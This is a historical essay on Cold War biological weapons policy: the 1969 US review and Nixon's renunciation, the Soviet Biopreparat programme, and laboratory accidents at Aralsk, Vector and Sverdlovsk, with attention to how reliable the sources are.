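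Political pressure grew in 1969. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, began a campaign for more openness after a television programme about the weapons. In July a leak of nerve agent on the Japanese island of Okinawa, which the United States then governed, injured about two dozen people. Congress reacted to the danger of testing. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) cites a law restricting open-air tests that took effect on 19 November 1969, six days before President Nixon announced his own decision.

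### How the review began

On 30 April 1969, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because, according to Wampler, he expected growing criticism of them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review on 28 May.

Laird wanted to separate chemical weapons from biological ones. He thought chemical weapons were useful for deterring a Soviet chemical attack, and feared that opponents of biological weapons would turn against them too. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers, summarises a meeting that summer at which he told his staff to stop using "CBW", the usual abbreviation for chemical and biological warfare. In August he insisted that officials consult him on the main policy papers. The Defense Department's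 contribution was late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October.

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of leading researchers outside the military, had already recommended that the United States give up offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger, sent him papers that argued the weapons were highly risky and had limited use. Meselson also argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from developing a cheap weapon that poorer enemies could copy.

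The review showed how little attention presidents had paid to the subject. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), written by officials from several departments, said that the country had never had a fully developed national policy on it and that nobody was known to have used biological weapons in modern times. The second claim was wrong, since Japan had used them in its attacks on Ningbo and Zhejiang. The American government had every reason to know this, because after the war its investigators had interviewed Ishii and his colleagues and protected them from prosecution in return for their data. The report, prepared for the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, therefore left out the best evidence of what happens when an army uses disease near its own troops. The omission was a failure of command, whether the writers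 did not know about the attacks or were keeping them secret from one another.

### The argument on 30 October

Officials from the main departments met at the White House on 30 October to discuss a draft. The minutes, in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep a full range of biological weapons. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for them, said that the military needed offensive weapons to test its defences. He added that if a treaty ever strictly limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it.

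Kissinger asked why anyone would need biological weapons in a war that was already nuclear. Vannoy said it would depend on how much destruction commanders wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked whether they could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that "the population could be prepared". The minutes do not record which population he meant or how anyone would prepare it without revealing the attack.

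This is the clearest sign in the papers that someone overestimated American control. The military had worked on these weapons for a quarter of a century, yet its representative had no better answer to an obvious question about where a disease would spread. He was more realistic about incapacitants, weapons meant to make people ill without killing them. When Kissinger asked whether they might kill people who were already weak, Vannoy accepted that some children, old people and patients with other illnesses would probably die.

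Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, doubted that commanders would choose biological weapons except in rare circumstances, because the incubation period delayed their effects and people's responses were uncertain. He also said there was little data on how well the weapons would work even against an island. When Kissinger summarised the case against lethal biological weapons, he said they were ineffective for retaliation, since it would take time to detect an attack, respond and wait for the enemy to fall ill, and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. He did not mention epidemics in that summary.

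The officials knew almost nothing about Soviet biological weapons. Edward Proctor of the CIA said that the agency had no information on Soviet plans for them, and that what it did have was ambiguous at best. Kissinger had heard from a Czech chemist about a major Soviet effort, but was unsure whether the chemist meant chemical or biological work. Vannoy added that the United States could not find a production plant without inspections on the ground.

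### The meeting on 18 November

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the paper that Kissinger gave Nixon on 17 November and the minutes of the National Security Council's meeting the next day. Kissinger recommended keeping only defensive research and enough offensive work to avoid technological surprise. He reported that every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed.

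Nixon opened the meeting by calling its topic "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that the programme was cheap, that reopening the Pine Bluff plant after a closure would take two to three years, and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. He then weakened his case by saying that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal programme focused on defence.

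Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, gave the most direct warning about control: "We don't know how it spreads and we are unsure about possible epidemics." He also noted the slow incubation and saw little value in the weapons for retaliation. Laird said the weapons did not deter anyone and the United States should renounce them. He had told Kissinger by telephone the evening before that nobody could support biological warfare, although people could support biological research.

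By the end, the members were mostly discussing how to announce the decision. Laird complained that the study had no plan for handling Congress and the public. Nixon asked for a positive statement that would show leadership while protecting national security.

Nixon announced the decision at the White House on 25 November 1969. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he presented it as one of several "major initiatives in the disarmament field". In his written statement, he said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and warned of global epidemics and harm to future generations.

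### Whether doubts about control drove the decision

Officials had raised doubts about control before Nixon's speech. In October the staff of the National Security Council called biological weapons "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could confidently confine their effects, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict. Kissinger's paper of 17 November also listed uncertainty about control and effectiveness among the reasons for giving them up.

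But officials treated unpredictability mainly as a military defect. The Council's staff argued that lethal biological weapons had no clear military use because they were unreliable and hard to control, would probably add nothing to an all-out nuclear war, and would take effect too late. Commanders can't plan an advance around a disease that might arrive a week late or infect their own side. The danger to humanity was much more prominent in the public statement than in the minutes, which hardly mention it.

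When officials worried about control, they were thinking about whether they could predict the consequences of an attack, and they seem to have taken containment at home more or less for granted. The recent accidents at Dugway and on Okinawa had both involved chemical weapons, so fear of losing containment would have given Nixon at least as much reason to give those up as to give up biological weapons, but he kept them for retaliation. None of the main arguments at either meeting concerned infections at Detrick.

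The low military value of biological weapons probably mattered most in Nixon's decision. It persuaded Laird and Kissinger, who had the greatest influence on the outcome, and even Wheeler's defence of the programme was half-hearted. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled the president saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon would probably have given up biological weapons even if they had been predictable, as long as they were still slow and redundant. He kept nuclear weapons, whose fallout also crosses borders, and he would probably have kept unpredictable biological weapons too if they had been vital to American defence.

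Officials may have underrated the weapons. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, describes the programme as reaching fruition after 25 years of effort, just when Nixon ended it. This does not refute DuBridge, because a field trial that shows how far a cloud travels over the sea cannot show how a disease will pass from person to person through a continent at war.

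Public opinion determined the timing of the renunciation and much of its form. Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism, and Wampler reports that DuBridge wanted wide publicity to overcome "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. The day after the announcement, Kissinger told the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this. A government that cared only about military value might have let the programme shrink quietly. Renouncing it publicly brought the government credit and helped Laird protect the chemical weapons he wanted to keep.

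There is less evidence that concern about proliferation shaped the decision. In the discussion on 30 October, everyone agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, but then moved on. Kissinger's summary for Nixon did not list the danger that other countries would imitate the American programme among the main arguments, though Meselson's warning may have influenced Kissinger in private. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), a case study for the National Defense University, also finds several motives behind the decision.

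Nixon recognised a risk, but he could act on it without giving up much. The Council's staff had called the foreign biological threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". In many races, leaders treat such uncertainty as a reason to assume the worst and go faster. American officials could stop because their nuclear weapons would deter a Soviet attack whether or not the Soviets had a biological programme. The Soviets did have one, and many people in Moscow thought the American renunciation was a trick.

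### What happened to the stocks

The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), replaced the label "CBW" with separate names for the chemical and biological programmes, as Laird had wanted. It limited biological work to defence, but still allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it. It also directed the Defense Department to propose how to dispose of the stocks and to keep improving safety controls.

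The order did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that do not multiply. Officials disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons, and Nixon renounced them separately in February 1970. The military destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

The CIA kept a small store from its own stocks in violation of the president's order. It had worked with Detrick since 1952 on poisons and disease agents for secret operations, including possible assassinations. A middle-ranking official had decided to keep some shellfish toxin, and the agency's leaders found out only years later. A Senate committee under Frank Church learned of the store in 1975.

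## The Soviet programme: secrecy, a misread rival and repeated accidents

Many Soviet officials dismissed Nixon's renunciation as a trick years before American senators learned of the CIA's hidden toxin. Between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet government decided to expand its own programme. If it was racing the United States, it was doing so while the United States was already ending its programme.

### Why Moscow expanded

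Soviet commanders had been losing interest in biological weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, recalled that the work was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*). Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unimportant. Soviet biology was also weak. Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and had banned it from teaching and research. Lysenko lost his power in 1964, but in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

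Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, wanted to close the gap. He probably learned from his many contacts in the West that biologists there were finding ways to alter genes. In 1970 or early 1971 he wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee, urging it to apply the new methods to weapons. Former colleagues remember him saying that the Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal. But several former weapons scientists also said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons and valued them for the influence and research money they brought him.

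His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since the 1950s and had to answer the officers who thought it useless. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had only pretended to stop and had moved the work into private companies and universities. His opponents would have found this very hard to disprove, because weapons research hidden in ordinary laboratories is difficult to detect from abroad.

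The two men succeeded, and Soviet genetics recovered partly because its supporters had presented it as a weapon. In 1971 the leadership issued a secret decree that gave priority to military biotechnology and led to the creation of Biopreparat. A second decree, in 1974, promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry.

### A rival that had stopped

Soviet fears of American biological weapons were well founded in 1967. That August, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers reviewed what they saw as a large and successful American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations to match it. By 1972 the United States no longer had an offensive biological programme, but Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them that American offensive work was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists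 thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

Soviet officials had some chance to check. In August 1972 the minister of health, Boris Petrovsky, led a party of four around former American weapons laboratories that were to become cancer research centres. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so his party saw the buildings much as the Army had left them, which is unlikely to have reassured them. Soviet officers also tended to read American publications as if they were Soviet ones. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a speculative article about future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, such an article would nearly always have meant the government approved of the idea.

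The American government had encouraged the error through a covert deception operation in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme the Federation of American Scientists reviewed in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call this "a horrendous mistake by the United States". They claim only that it may have strengthened a belief that Soviet officials already held. The false story probably made little difference while the United States still had a real offensive programme. It became much more harmful once Nixon had closed that programme, because it gave Soviet analysts a reason to think that the work was continuing in secret.

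Not everyone in Moscow was deceived. Zilinskas is sure that the heads of the KGB and military intelligence had access to raw reports showing that the Americans had given up their weapons, but they did not necessarily pass those reports down. Military intelligence often sent the General Staff exaggerated figures for American strength, which helped generals and arms manufacturers win money for new projects.

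Belief in an American programme changed how much the Soviet Union spent and how fast it moved, so by the definition used here it was racing. A biochemist wanted laboratories and a general wanted to keep his command, but neither could have persuaded the leadership if it had not been afraid of falling behind. The belief survived because the people best placed to correct it had the most to lose by doing so. Fear of China may have contributed too. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China would have been the target.

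The belief explains the programme's later years less well. Smithson reports that in the winter of 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan for new agents and production plants. That was 18 years after Nixon's announcement, and by then tens of thousands of people depended on the programme for their jobs.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake. In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons, because their effects were delayed and unpredictable and the Soviet population was vulnerable to them. Smithson calls this "far off the mark", since Soviet plans for total war included biological attacks on the United States and its allies, some of them with contagious diseases. The CIA was perhaps less wrong about 1969 than about the years that followed. If Domaradskij is right, some Soviet commanders did doubt the weapons then,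 though mainly because they had nuclear ones. The analysts mistook these temporary doubts for settled policy. Tucker and Zilinskas think American intelligence learned of Soviet work on smallpox weapons only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the programme's first defector, told British officials about it.

### Working for Biopreparat

The programme's employees worked long hours, and their superiors often urged them to make better weapons than America's. The government paid them well and let them use special shops and holiday resorts, but many lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. New recruits found it odd that they were not allowed to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Smithson describes one recruit who vomited within minutes of learning what the work was for. Many employees objected to the work in private but felt they could not leave.

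These conditions were bad for safety because tired workers make more mistakes, and workers who are forbidden to talk to the laboratory next door cannot learn from its accidents. Biopreparat's staff could hardly have held anything like Detrick's annual safety meetings under such rules.

An employee who thought a procedure dangerous had nobody independent to tell. Censors reviewed all newspapers and broadcasts, and the parliament approved whatever the Party had decided. The KGB watched the staff constantly, and the programme had its own courts, judges and lawyers. A worker could presumably still report a faulty seal to a supervisor, but if the supervisor ignored the report, pursuing it would have meant questioning a secret programme in front of the KGB.

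Managers also had reasons to hide problems. Smithson writes that Soviet citizens soon realised the five-year plans' targets were unrealistic and began falsifying production records. She is describing the whole economy, and there is no direct evidence that weapons institutes falsified their safety records. But their directors had made careers in the same system, and a director willing to invent output to please a ministry would have at least as much reason to leave an infection out of the records.

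Even so, the government took the danger seriously enough to spend heavily on containment. Many institutes had high-containment suites with airlocks, filtered air kept at low pressure, and protective suits with their own air supply. They also had isolation wards for infected staff and separate plants to treat waste. The programme's equipment resembled Detrick's, but it had much weaker ways of finding out when the equipment or the people using it had failed.

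### Plague in Moscow

An accident before the Second World War had already shown that an infection could leave a laboratory unnoticed. Abram Berlin, deputy director of an army biological institute outside Moscow, infected himself with plague while working on a new vaccine. He felt well enough to travel into the capital to report on his progress. Two people there caught the disease from him, and all three died. Zilinskas credits local health officials with stopping it from spreading further. He adds that the Kremlin decided the institute had endangered Moscow and moved it to an island in Lake Seliger, about 350 kilometres away.

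The date of the accident is doubtful. Zilinskas puts it in 1937, as he and Tucker had done earlier, relying on an unpublished history by Domaradskij. Russian accounts usually place the outbreak in December 1939 and describe Berlin as deputy director of the anti-plague institute in Saratov. If those accounts are right, his death cannot have caused a move made in 1937. Zilinskas also calls the disease bubonic plague, although the form that spreads easily from person to person is pneumonic.

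If Zilinskas's version is correct, Soviet leaders recognised a risk and acted to reduce it, but they drew a rather narrow lesson. Berlin had carried the plague to Moscow himself, and a scientist infected on an island could also travel to a city before he felt ill. Keeping staff under observation after dangerous experiments would have addressed this risk more directly. The authorities kept the outbreak quiet, so other laboratories had little chance to learn even the narrow lesson.

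The government soon forgot it in any case, and during the war moved the institute to an old hospital in the city of Kirov. In 1949 scientists began work at a new military plant in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city, where an anthrax release killed dozens of people in 1979.

### Smallpox in Aralsk

On 11 August 1971 a 24-year-old fisheries scientist came home to Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the Aral Sea, after several weeks on the research ship *Lev Berg*. She developed a fever and a rash but soon recovered. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill on 27 August, and a doctor diagnosed hives. He had smallpox, but the Soviet Union had not reported a case for ten years, and doctors recognised the disease only on 21 September, in a young woman who was probably the boy's teacher. She and two babies died, and none of the three had been vaccinated.

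Ten people caught smallpox in all. Once officials knew the disease was smallpox, they vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds on the edge of the city and stopped almost all transport. Zilinskas later gave the year as 1972 and the number of deaths as five, but the Kazakh health officials who managed the outbreak recorded three deaths in a confidential report in October 1971. Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation of that report.

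The officials concluded that the scientist had caught smallpox at one of the ports where her ship had called. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which published the translation of their report, the officials did not know that the Ministry of Defence tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the same sea. Alan Zelicoff, an American doctor who analysed the report and interviewed the scientist by telephone in 2002, argued that a weapons test had infected her as the ship passed south of the island.

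The timing does little to support his argument, because the dates fit an infection on shore equally well. Smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to produce symptoms, and the woman remembered falling ill on 11 or 12 August, so she was probably infected at the end of July. The ship was probably south of the island on about 30 July, and the wind there usually blew from the north, towards the ship. But the ship also called at ports on 29 and 31 July.

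Much therefore depends on whether she left the ship. She told Zelicoff that she had not, because only the men could go ashore. The officials wrote in 1971 that she had visited three ports and bought a towel, some fabric and a dress, all of which could have carried the virus. In comments published by Tucker and Zilinskas, the epidemiologist Jack Woodall thought that she had no reason to lie, but that she might have forgotten asking someone else to buy the things for her. He also doubted that the virus could have stayed infectious in the air from the island to the ship.

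Donald Henderson, who had directed the campaign to eradicate smallpox, made a similar objection. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), he pointed out that the disease still occurred in Afghanistan and could have reached one of the ports. Afghanistan recorded 482 cases in the first eight months of 1971. But anyone bringing it from there would have had to cross other Soviet republics, and Zelicoff says that epidemiologists looked for more cases around the Aral Sea and found none. A lack of published cases would mean little, because the Soviet government often concealed epidemics from foreigners. But these investigators were writing for their own superiors and trying to find an imported source, so they would have had good reason to mention any other cases they found.

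The other main evidence comes from Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general who had been one of the country's most senior health officials. RFE/RL (2002) quotes an interview he gave to a Moscow newspaper in 2001. He said the army had been testing smallpox on the island and that the ship had come within 15 kilometres of it, although it was supposed to stay 40 kilometres away. When he told Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, Andropov "ordered me not to say another word about it".

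Burgasov is a poor witness. He had spread the false official explanation for the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths, and he wrongly said that everyone infected at Aralsk had died. But his earlier lie protected the weapons programme, whereas this statement damaged it. Two former Biopreparat scientists supported his account, but neither had been there. Ken Alibek told RFE/RL that he had left the story out of his book because it was hearsay.

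A weapons test seems the more likely source, mainly because nobody found a chain of cases leading to the ship. This is unproven, and Woodall thought the evidence was insufficient to choose between a test and an infection in port. Zelicoff also suggested that the virus was unusually dangerous or could resist the vaccine, but the case for this is much weaker. Henderson and others pointed out that ten cases were too few to show it and that vaccination had helped to end the outbreak.

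If a test was the source, the ministry had recognised some of the danger, since it had chosen a remote island and told ships to keep away. But like the captain who released plague near the *Carella*, it mistakenly relied on civilian sailors to stay out of an area without making sure that they did. It also seems to have misjudged how well vaccination would protect people on the mainland. Zilinskas describes the Soviet population as almost completely protected against smallpox. Yet when officials examined people in Aralsk, about a quarter of the youngest schoolchildren had never been vaccinated, and about a fifth of the people examined reacted to the vaccine as if they had no immunity. The speed of the later campaign shows that the government could easily have vaccinated the city before any test.

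Officials did learn how to contain an outbreak, but apparently they did not share what they learned. They did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, although international rules required it. Zelicoff finds this suspicious, because the Soviet Union had proposed the eradication campaign and reported imported cases in earlier years. Woodall replies that Soviet governments routinely hid epidemics. In either case, neighbouring countries received no warning of a disease that travellers could have carried to them. The military went on testing weapons on the island until the Soviet Union collapsed.

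### Nikolai Ustinov

Vector, Biopreparat's virology institute in Siberia, had far better containment than was available to Berlin. In the spring of 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, who ran one of its divisions, was injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus, which causes an often fatal bleeding fever. He was wearing thin gloves instead of the thick ones staff normally used with animals, and he pricked himself with the needle. Smithson places the accident in May, but Tucker and Zilinskas report that Ustinov died on 30 April.

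Vector had no stock of antiserum, a preparation of antibodies that might have helped fight the infection. Smithson, relying on Alibek, attributes Ustinov's death to this. That is uncertain, because nobody had shown that any treatment worked reliably against Marburg. Still, despite its airlocks and filters, Vector was not very well prepared for an infection, since it kept the virus without stocking even an unproven treatment.

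One careless moment by an experienced scientist does not show that the institute's leaders had misjudged their control, any more than Bacon's death did at Porton Down, but their response is more revealing. According to Alibek, researchers developed virus taken from Ustinov's body, and in 1990 the Ministry of Defence approved it as a weapon and named it after him. The leaders evidently learned something about weapons from his death, but it is less clear what they learned about safety, since another Vector employee caught the same virus within about three years and survived.

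The institute's secrecy also kept Ustinov's death from outsiders. International rules had required governments to report smallpox to the World Health Organization in 1971, but they did not require them to report Marburg infections, even though a warning could have helped other laboratories working with the virus. Tucker and Zilinskas learned the date of his death from a former weapons scientist who still did not want to be named 11 years later. Doctors described the second infection in a Russian medical journal in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

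### How far the sources can be trusted

There were surely more accidents than these three, but nobody can say how many. The Russian government still keeps the top-level papers secret and has made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme. The officers who ran it have either said nothing or denied that it was offensive. Historians rely instead on Biopreparat's former staff, who did not have the clearances to know why the leadership made its decisions. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

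The account of Alibek, the most important defector, is particularly hard to assess. The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated Soviet production and capacity. Americans who later visited the plants found enormous capacity, which supports part of his account. But the plants may not have run at full output, and he may have repeated in good faith figures that managers had already inflated. He also seems to have been wrong about missiles. Smithson, drawing partly on his account, describes plans to put smallpox and plague on a new long-range missile, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody ever completed or tested such a system.

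People can also suspect the programme of more harm than the evidence supports. In a foreword to the Aralsk report, the Kazakh scientist Bakyt Atshabar says that weapons tests almost certainly killed hundreds of thousands of saiga antelope in 1984 and 1989. Soviet officials had blamed pasteurellosis, a bacterial disease. They often invented such explanations, but this one may have been true, because a similar disease killed more than 200,000 saiga in Kazakhstan in 2015, long after the test site had closed.

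Scientists might still be able to determine the source of the Aralsk outbreak. If tissue or virus from the victims survives, they could compare it with smallpox from Afghanistan. In July 2002 Zelicoff and three colleagues wrote to Vector's director to ask for help, but by that autumn they had received neither samples nor answers.

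## Sverdlovsk, 1979: anthrax released from a military plant

Nearly eight years after the Aralsk outbreak, a much deadlier one struck Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. This time, local pathologists kept samples and notes. These helped establish that anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city on 2 April 1979 and killed at least 66 people, though how the spores got out is less certain.

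### A missing filter

The plant belonged to the Ministry of Defence and stood in a closed settlement called Compound 19. The usual account of the accident comes from Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat defector. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said that workers had removed a filter from an exhaust system and not put it back, and that the next shift had started the machinery.

According to the newspaper Dawn, Alibek wrote in his 1999 book that he had heard the filter was clogged and the outgoing shift left a note asking the incoming one to replace it. In Bionity's reference article *Sverdlovsk Anthrax leak*, which gives a similar account, the technician leaves the note but does not record the filter's removal in the logbook. The next shift's supervisor checks the logbook, finds nothing unusual and turns the machines on.

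If this account is right, the technician and the supervisor both acted sensibly, but the supervisor looked for a warning in a different place from where the technician had left one. Apparently nothing in the plant stopped the machines from running without a filter, so containment depended on one person finding another's note. Alibek thought somebody noticed within an hour and a half, whereas *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives several hours.

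Alibek did not see any of this. He based his account on what he overheard several colleagues say, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, write that people involved in the programme blamed a missing filter, though Alibek may be one of them. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that a few people inside the base knew about missing filters at the time. The missing-filter story is plausible, and nobody has offered a better one, but outsiders have never seen a plant record that confirms it.

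Alibek puts the accident on Friday 30 March, which is probably wrong. The victims' movements point to Monday 2 April, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas cite a Russian source that gives the evening or night of 2 to 3 April. When the Frontline interviewer asked Alibek whether the filter was still missing on the Monday, he doubted that the plant could have run without one for so long.

In January 1980 a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt reported an explosion at a military facility and roughly a thousand deaths, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988). Informants told American intelligence of a loud bang. According to Smithson, they also said that seven or eight army reservists had died four days later, within hours of reaching hospital. That conflicts with the case list scientists later compiled, which includes five reservists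 who died between 11 April and 3 May. The official American account still included an exploding pressurised system, according to Chas Bartolome (2022), but no good evidence of a blast has emerged.

### How a map identified the plant

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had sent Kissinger papers against biological weapons, took a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team had to reconstruct the list of victims for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). They started with 68 names that the Russian government was using to compensate families. They checked these against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. Preserved tissue from three of the people listed did not support a diagnosis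 of anthrax. The team removed those three and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

Many victims had been at work when they caught the disease, so their home addresses did not reliably show where they had been exposed. The team asked where each patient had spent the daytime in the first week of April. It had enough information on 66 patients, some of whom had survived. Of these, 57 had spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, and a fourth was working temporarily in the same district.

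The five reservists' movements narrowed down the date. They lived and worked elsewhere in the city but attended classes that week at an army base next to the plant. A diary showed that the classes began on 2 April, and the men went home every evening, so they had probably breathed in the spores during the day. The first known victim fell ill on 4 April. Between the start of classes and that first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening, according to records from the city's airport. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the airport's reports show such a wind.

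Animals had also died along the same line. Livestock caught anthrax that April in six villages beyond the southern edge of the city. The furthest was Abramovo, 50 kilometres from the plant, where the first two sheep died on 5 April. Contaminated meat would have travelled along roads and through markets, so there is no reason to expect that its path would have followed the wind.

A few details fit this account less well. According to one document, a sheep was slaughtered on 28 March, before the release, though the team found no record of a diagnosis. Anthrax had occurred naturally in the region since before the revolution, so an unrelated case would not be surprising. The team also could not explain why nobody under 24 appeared among the people who had inhaled the spores.

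The death toll is fairly reliable but may be incomplete. The team did not interview anyone in Compound 19, where five of the listed victims had lived, so it may have missed deaths there. Soviet doctors reported 64 deaths, and some witnesses spoke of about 105. The number of people who fell ill and recovered is much less certain, because the Soviet total of 96 cases implies 32 survivors, nearly three times as many as the team traced.

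The team also could not determine what the plant had been doing. It estimated that very little material had escaped, so defensive research remained possible. American weapons specialists thought the release must have been far larger and, as Wampler and Blanton report, "hooted" at the estimate. Alibek and Zilinskas both describe a production plant. The dispute does not affect the conclusion about where the spores came from, since that rests on the map and the wind direction.

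### Who knew, and what the doctors heard

Anthrax takes at least a couple of days to make people ill. If the plant's staff noticed the missing filter as quickly as Alibek believes, the military had until 4 April to warn the city's doctors, but there is no sign that it did.

*Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, Meselson's (1986) notes of talks with Soviet doctors, reports that the first two patients seemed to have blocked intestines. Surgeons operated, found no blockage and called in Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist from Moscow. He arrived on 6 April and suspected anthrax the next day. Laboratory tests confirmed it on 10 or 11 April, and by the end of the 11th at least 21 people had died.

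Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy minister of health, then took charge. He had earlier been one of two deputy heads of the country's defence against biological weapons, as Zilinskas records, so he was better placed than most doctors to suspect the plant. About ten days after the accident, according to Smithson's account of the informants' reports, a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat was to blame. The doctors now knew they were treating anthrax, but they had been given a false explanation of how their patients caught it.

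Some of the country's most powerful officials seem to have known more. American intelligence reported that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had come to Sverdlovsk, which would be unusual for an outbreak caused by bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, later recalled that the official conclusion had blamed a dog and that he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. Yeltsin said Andropov telephoned Ustinov and ordered the production facilities scrapped.

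Yeltsin told this story in 1992, when he had good reason to distance himself from the cover-up, and he did not make clear when he learned the truth. But if he was even roughly right, the heads of the KGB and the armed forces knew the cause while the region's most senior politician was getting a false account.

### The meat story

The false explanation was plausible because anthrax was common among the region's livestock. A Soviet journal reported in 1980 that a court had sentenced two people for slaughtering sick animals and selling the meat. When the American embassy asked what had happened in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government also blamed contaminated meat.

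Meselson had doubted the American case since 1980, when the CIA asked him to review it. Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence* lists requests to visit the city from 1983 onwards, including one that a Soviet official refused in May 1986. That August the Soviet government invited him to Moscow instead. Burgasov, Nikiforov and two colleagues told him that a civilian factory outside Sverdlovsk had made animal feed from slaughterhouse waste without sterilising it properly, and that its workers had not recorded sterilisation times or taken pressure readings. If Alibek is right, a similar failure in record-keeping had led to the release from the military plant.

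The infected-meat explanation had weak points. About 30 per cent of the patients worked at a ceramics factory south of the plant, which the doctors attributed to a delivery of infected beef on 8 April. That delivery could not account for any workers who were already ill, and by the doctors' own figures, 22 people had gone to hospital by the end of 7 April.

In April 1988 Burgasov, Nikiforov and another Soviet doctor presented their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. Nikiforov showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. Meselson wrote afterwards that the account was "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the account.

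Meselson was wrong, and the American intelligence agencies were right that the anthrax came from a military plant. But he had some reason to doubt them, because their evidence was mostly second-hand and some of their details were wrong. Their analysts could not see how inhaled spores could go on killing people for nearly two months, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause illness, but neither side seems to have remembered them. Meselson also kept asking to visit the city, and he published the evidence against his earlier view when he found it.

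Some of the Soviet doctors may have believed what they told him. Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in the intensive care unit and interpreted at the Moscow talks, later co-wrote the paper that disproved the meat story. Chas Bartolome quotes Leitenberg as calling the 1986 and 1988 presentations "a consciously contrived fraud". Whoever devised the story must have known it was false, but the people who repeated it may not all have known.

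Soviet journalists began to question the official version in 1990, and local doctors told them they had doubts too. In February 1992 Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, privately told President George Bush that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the outbreak. In May he told a Moscow newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military development was the cause". He did not explain how the accident had happened.

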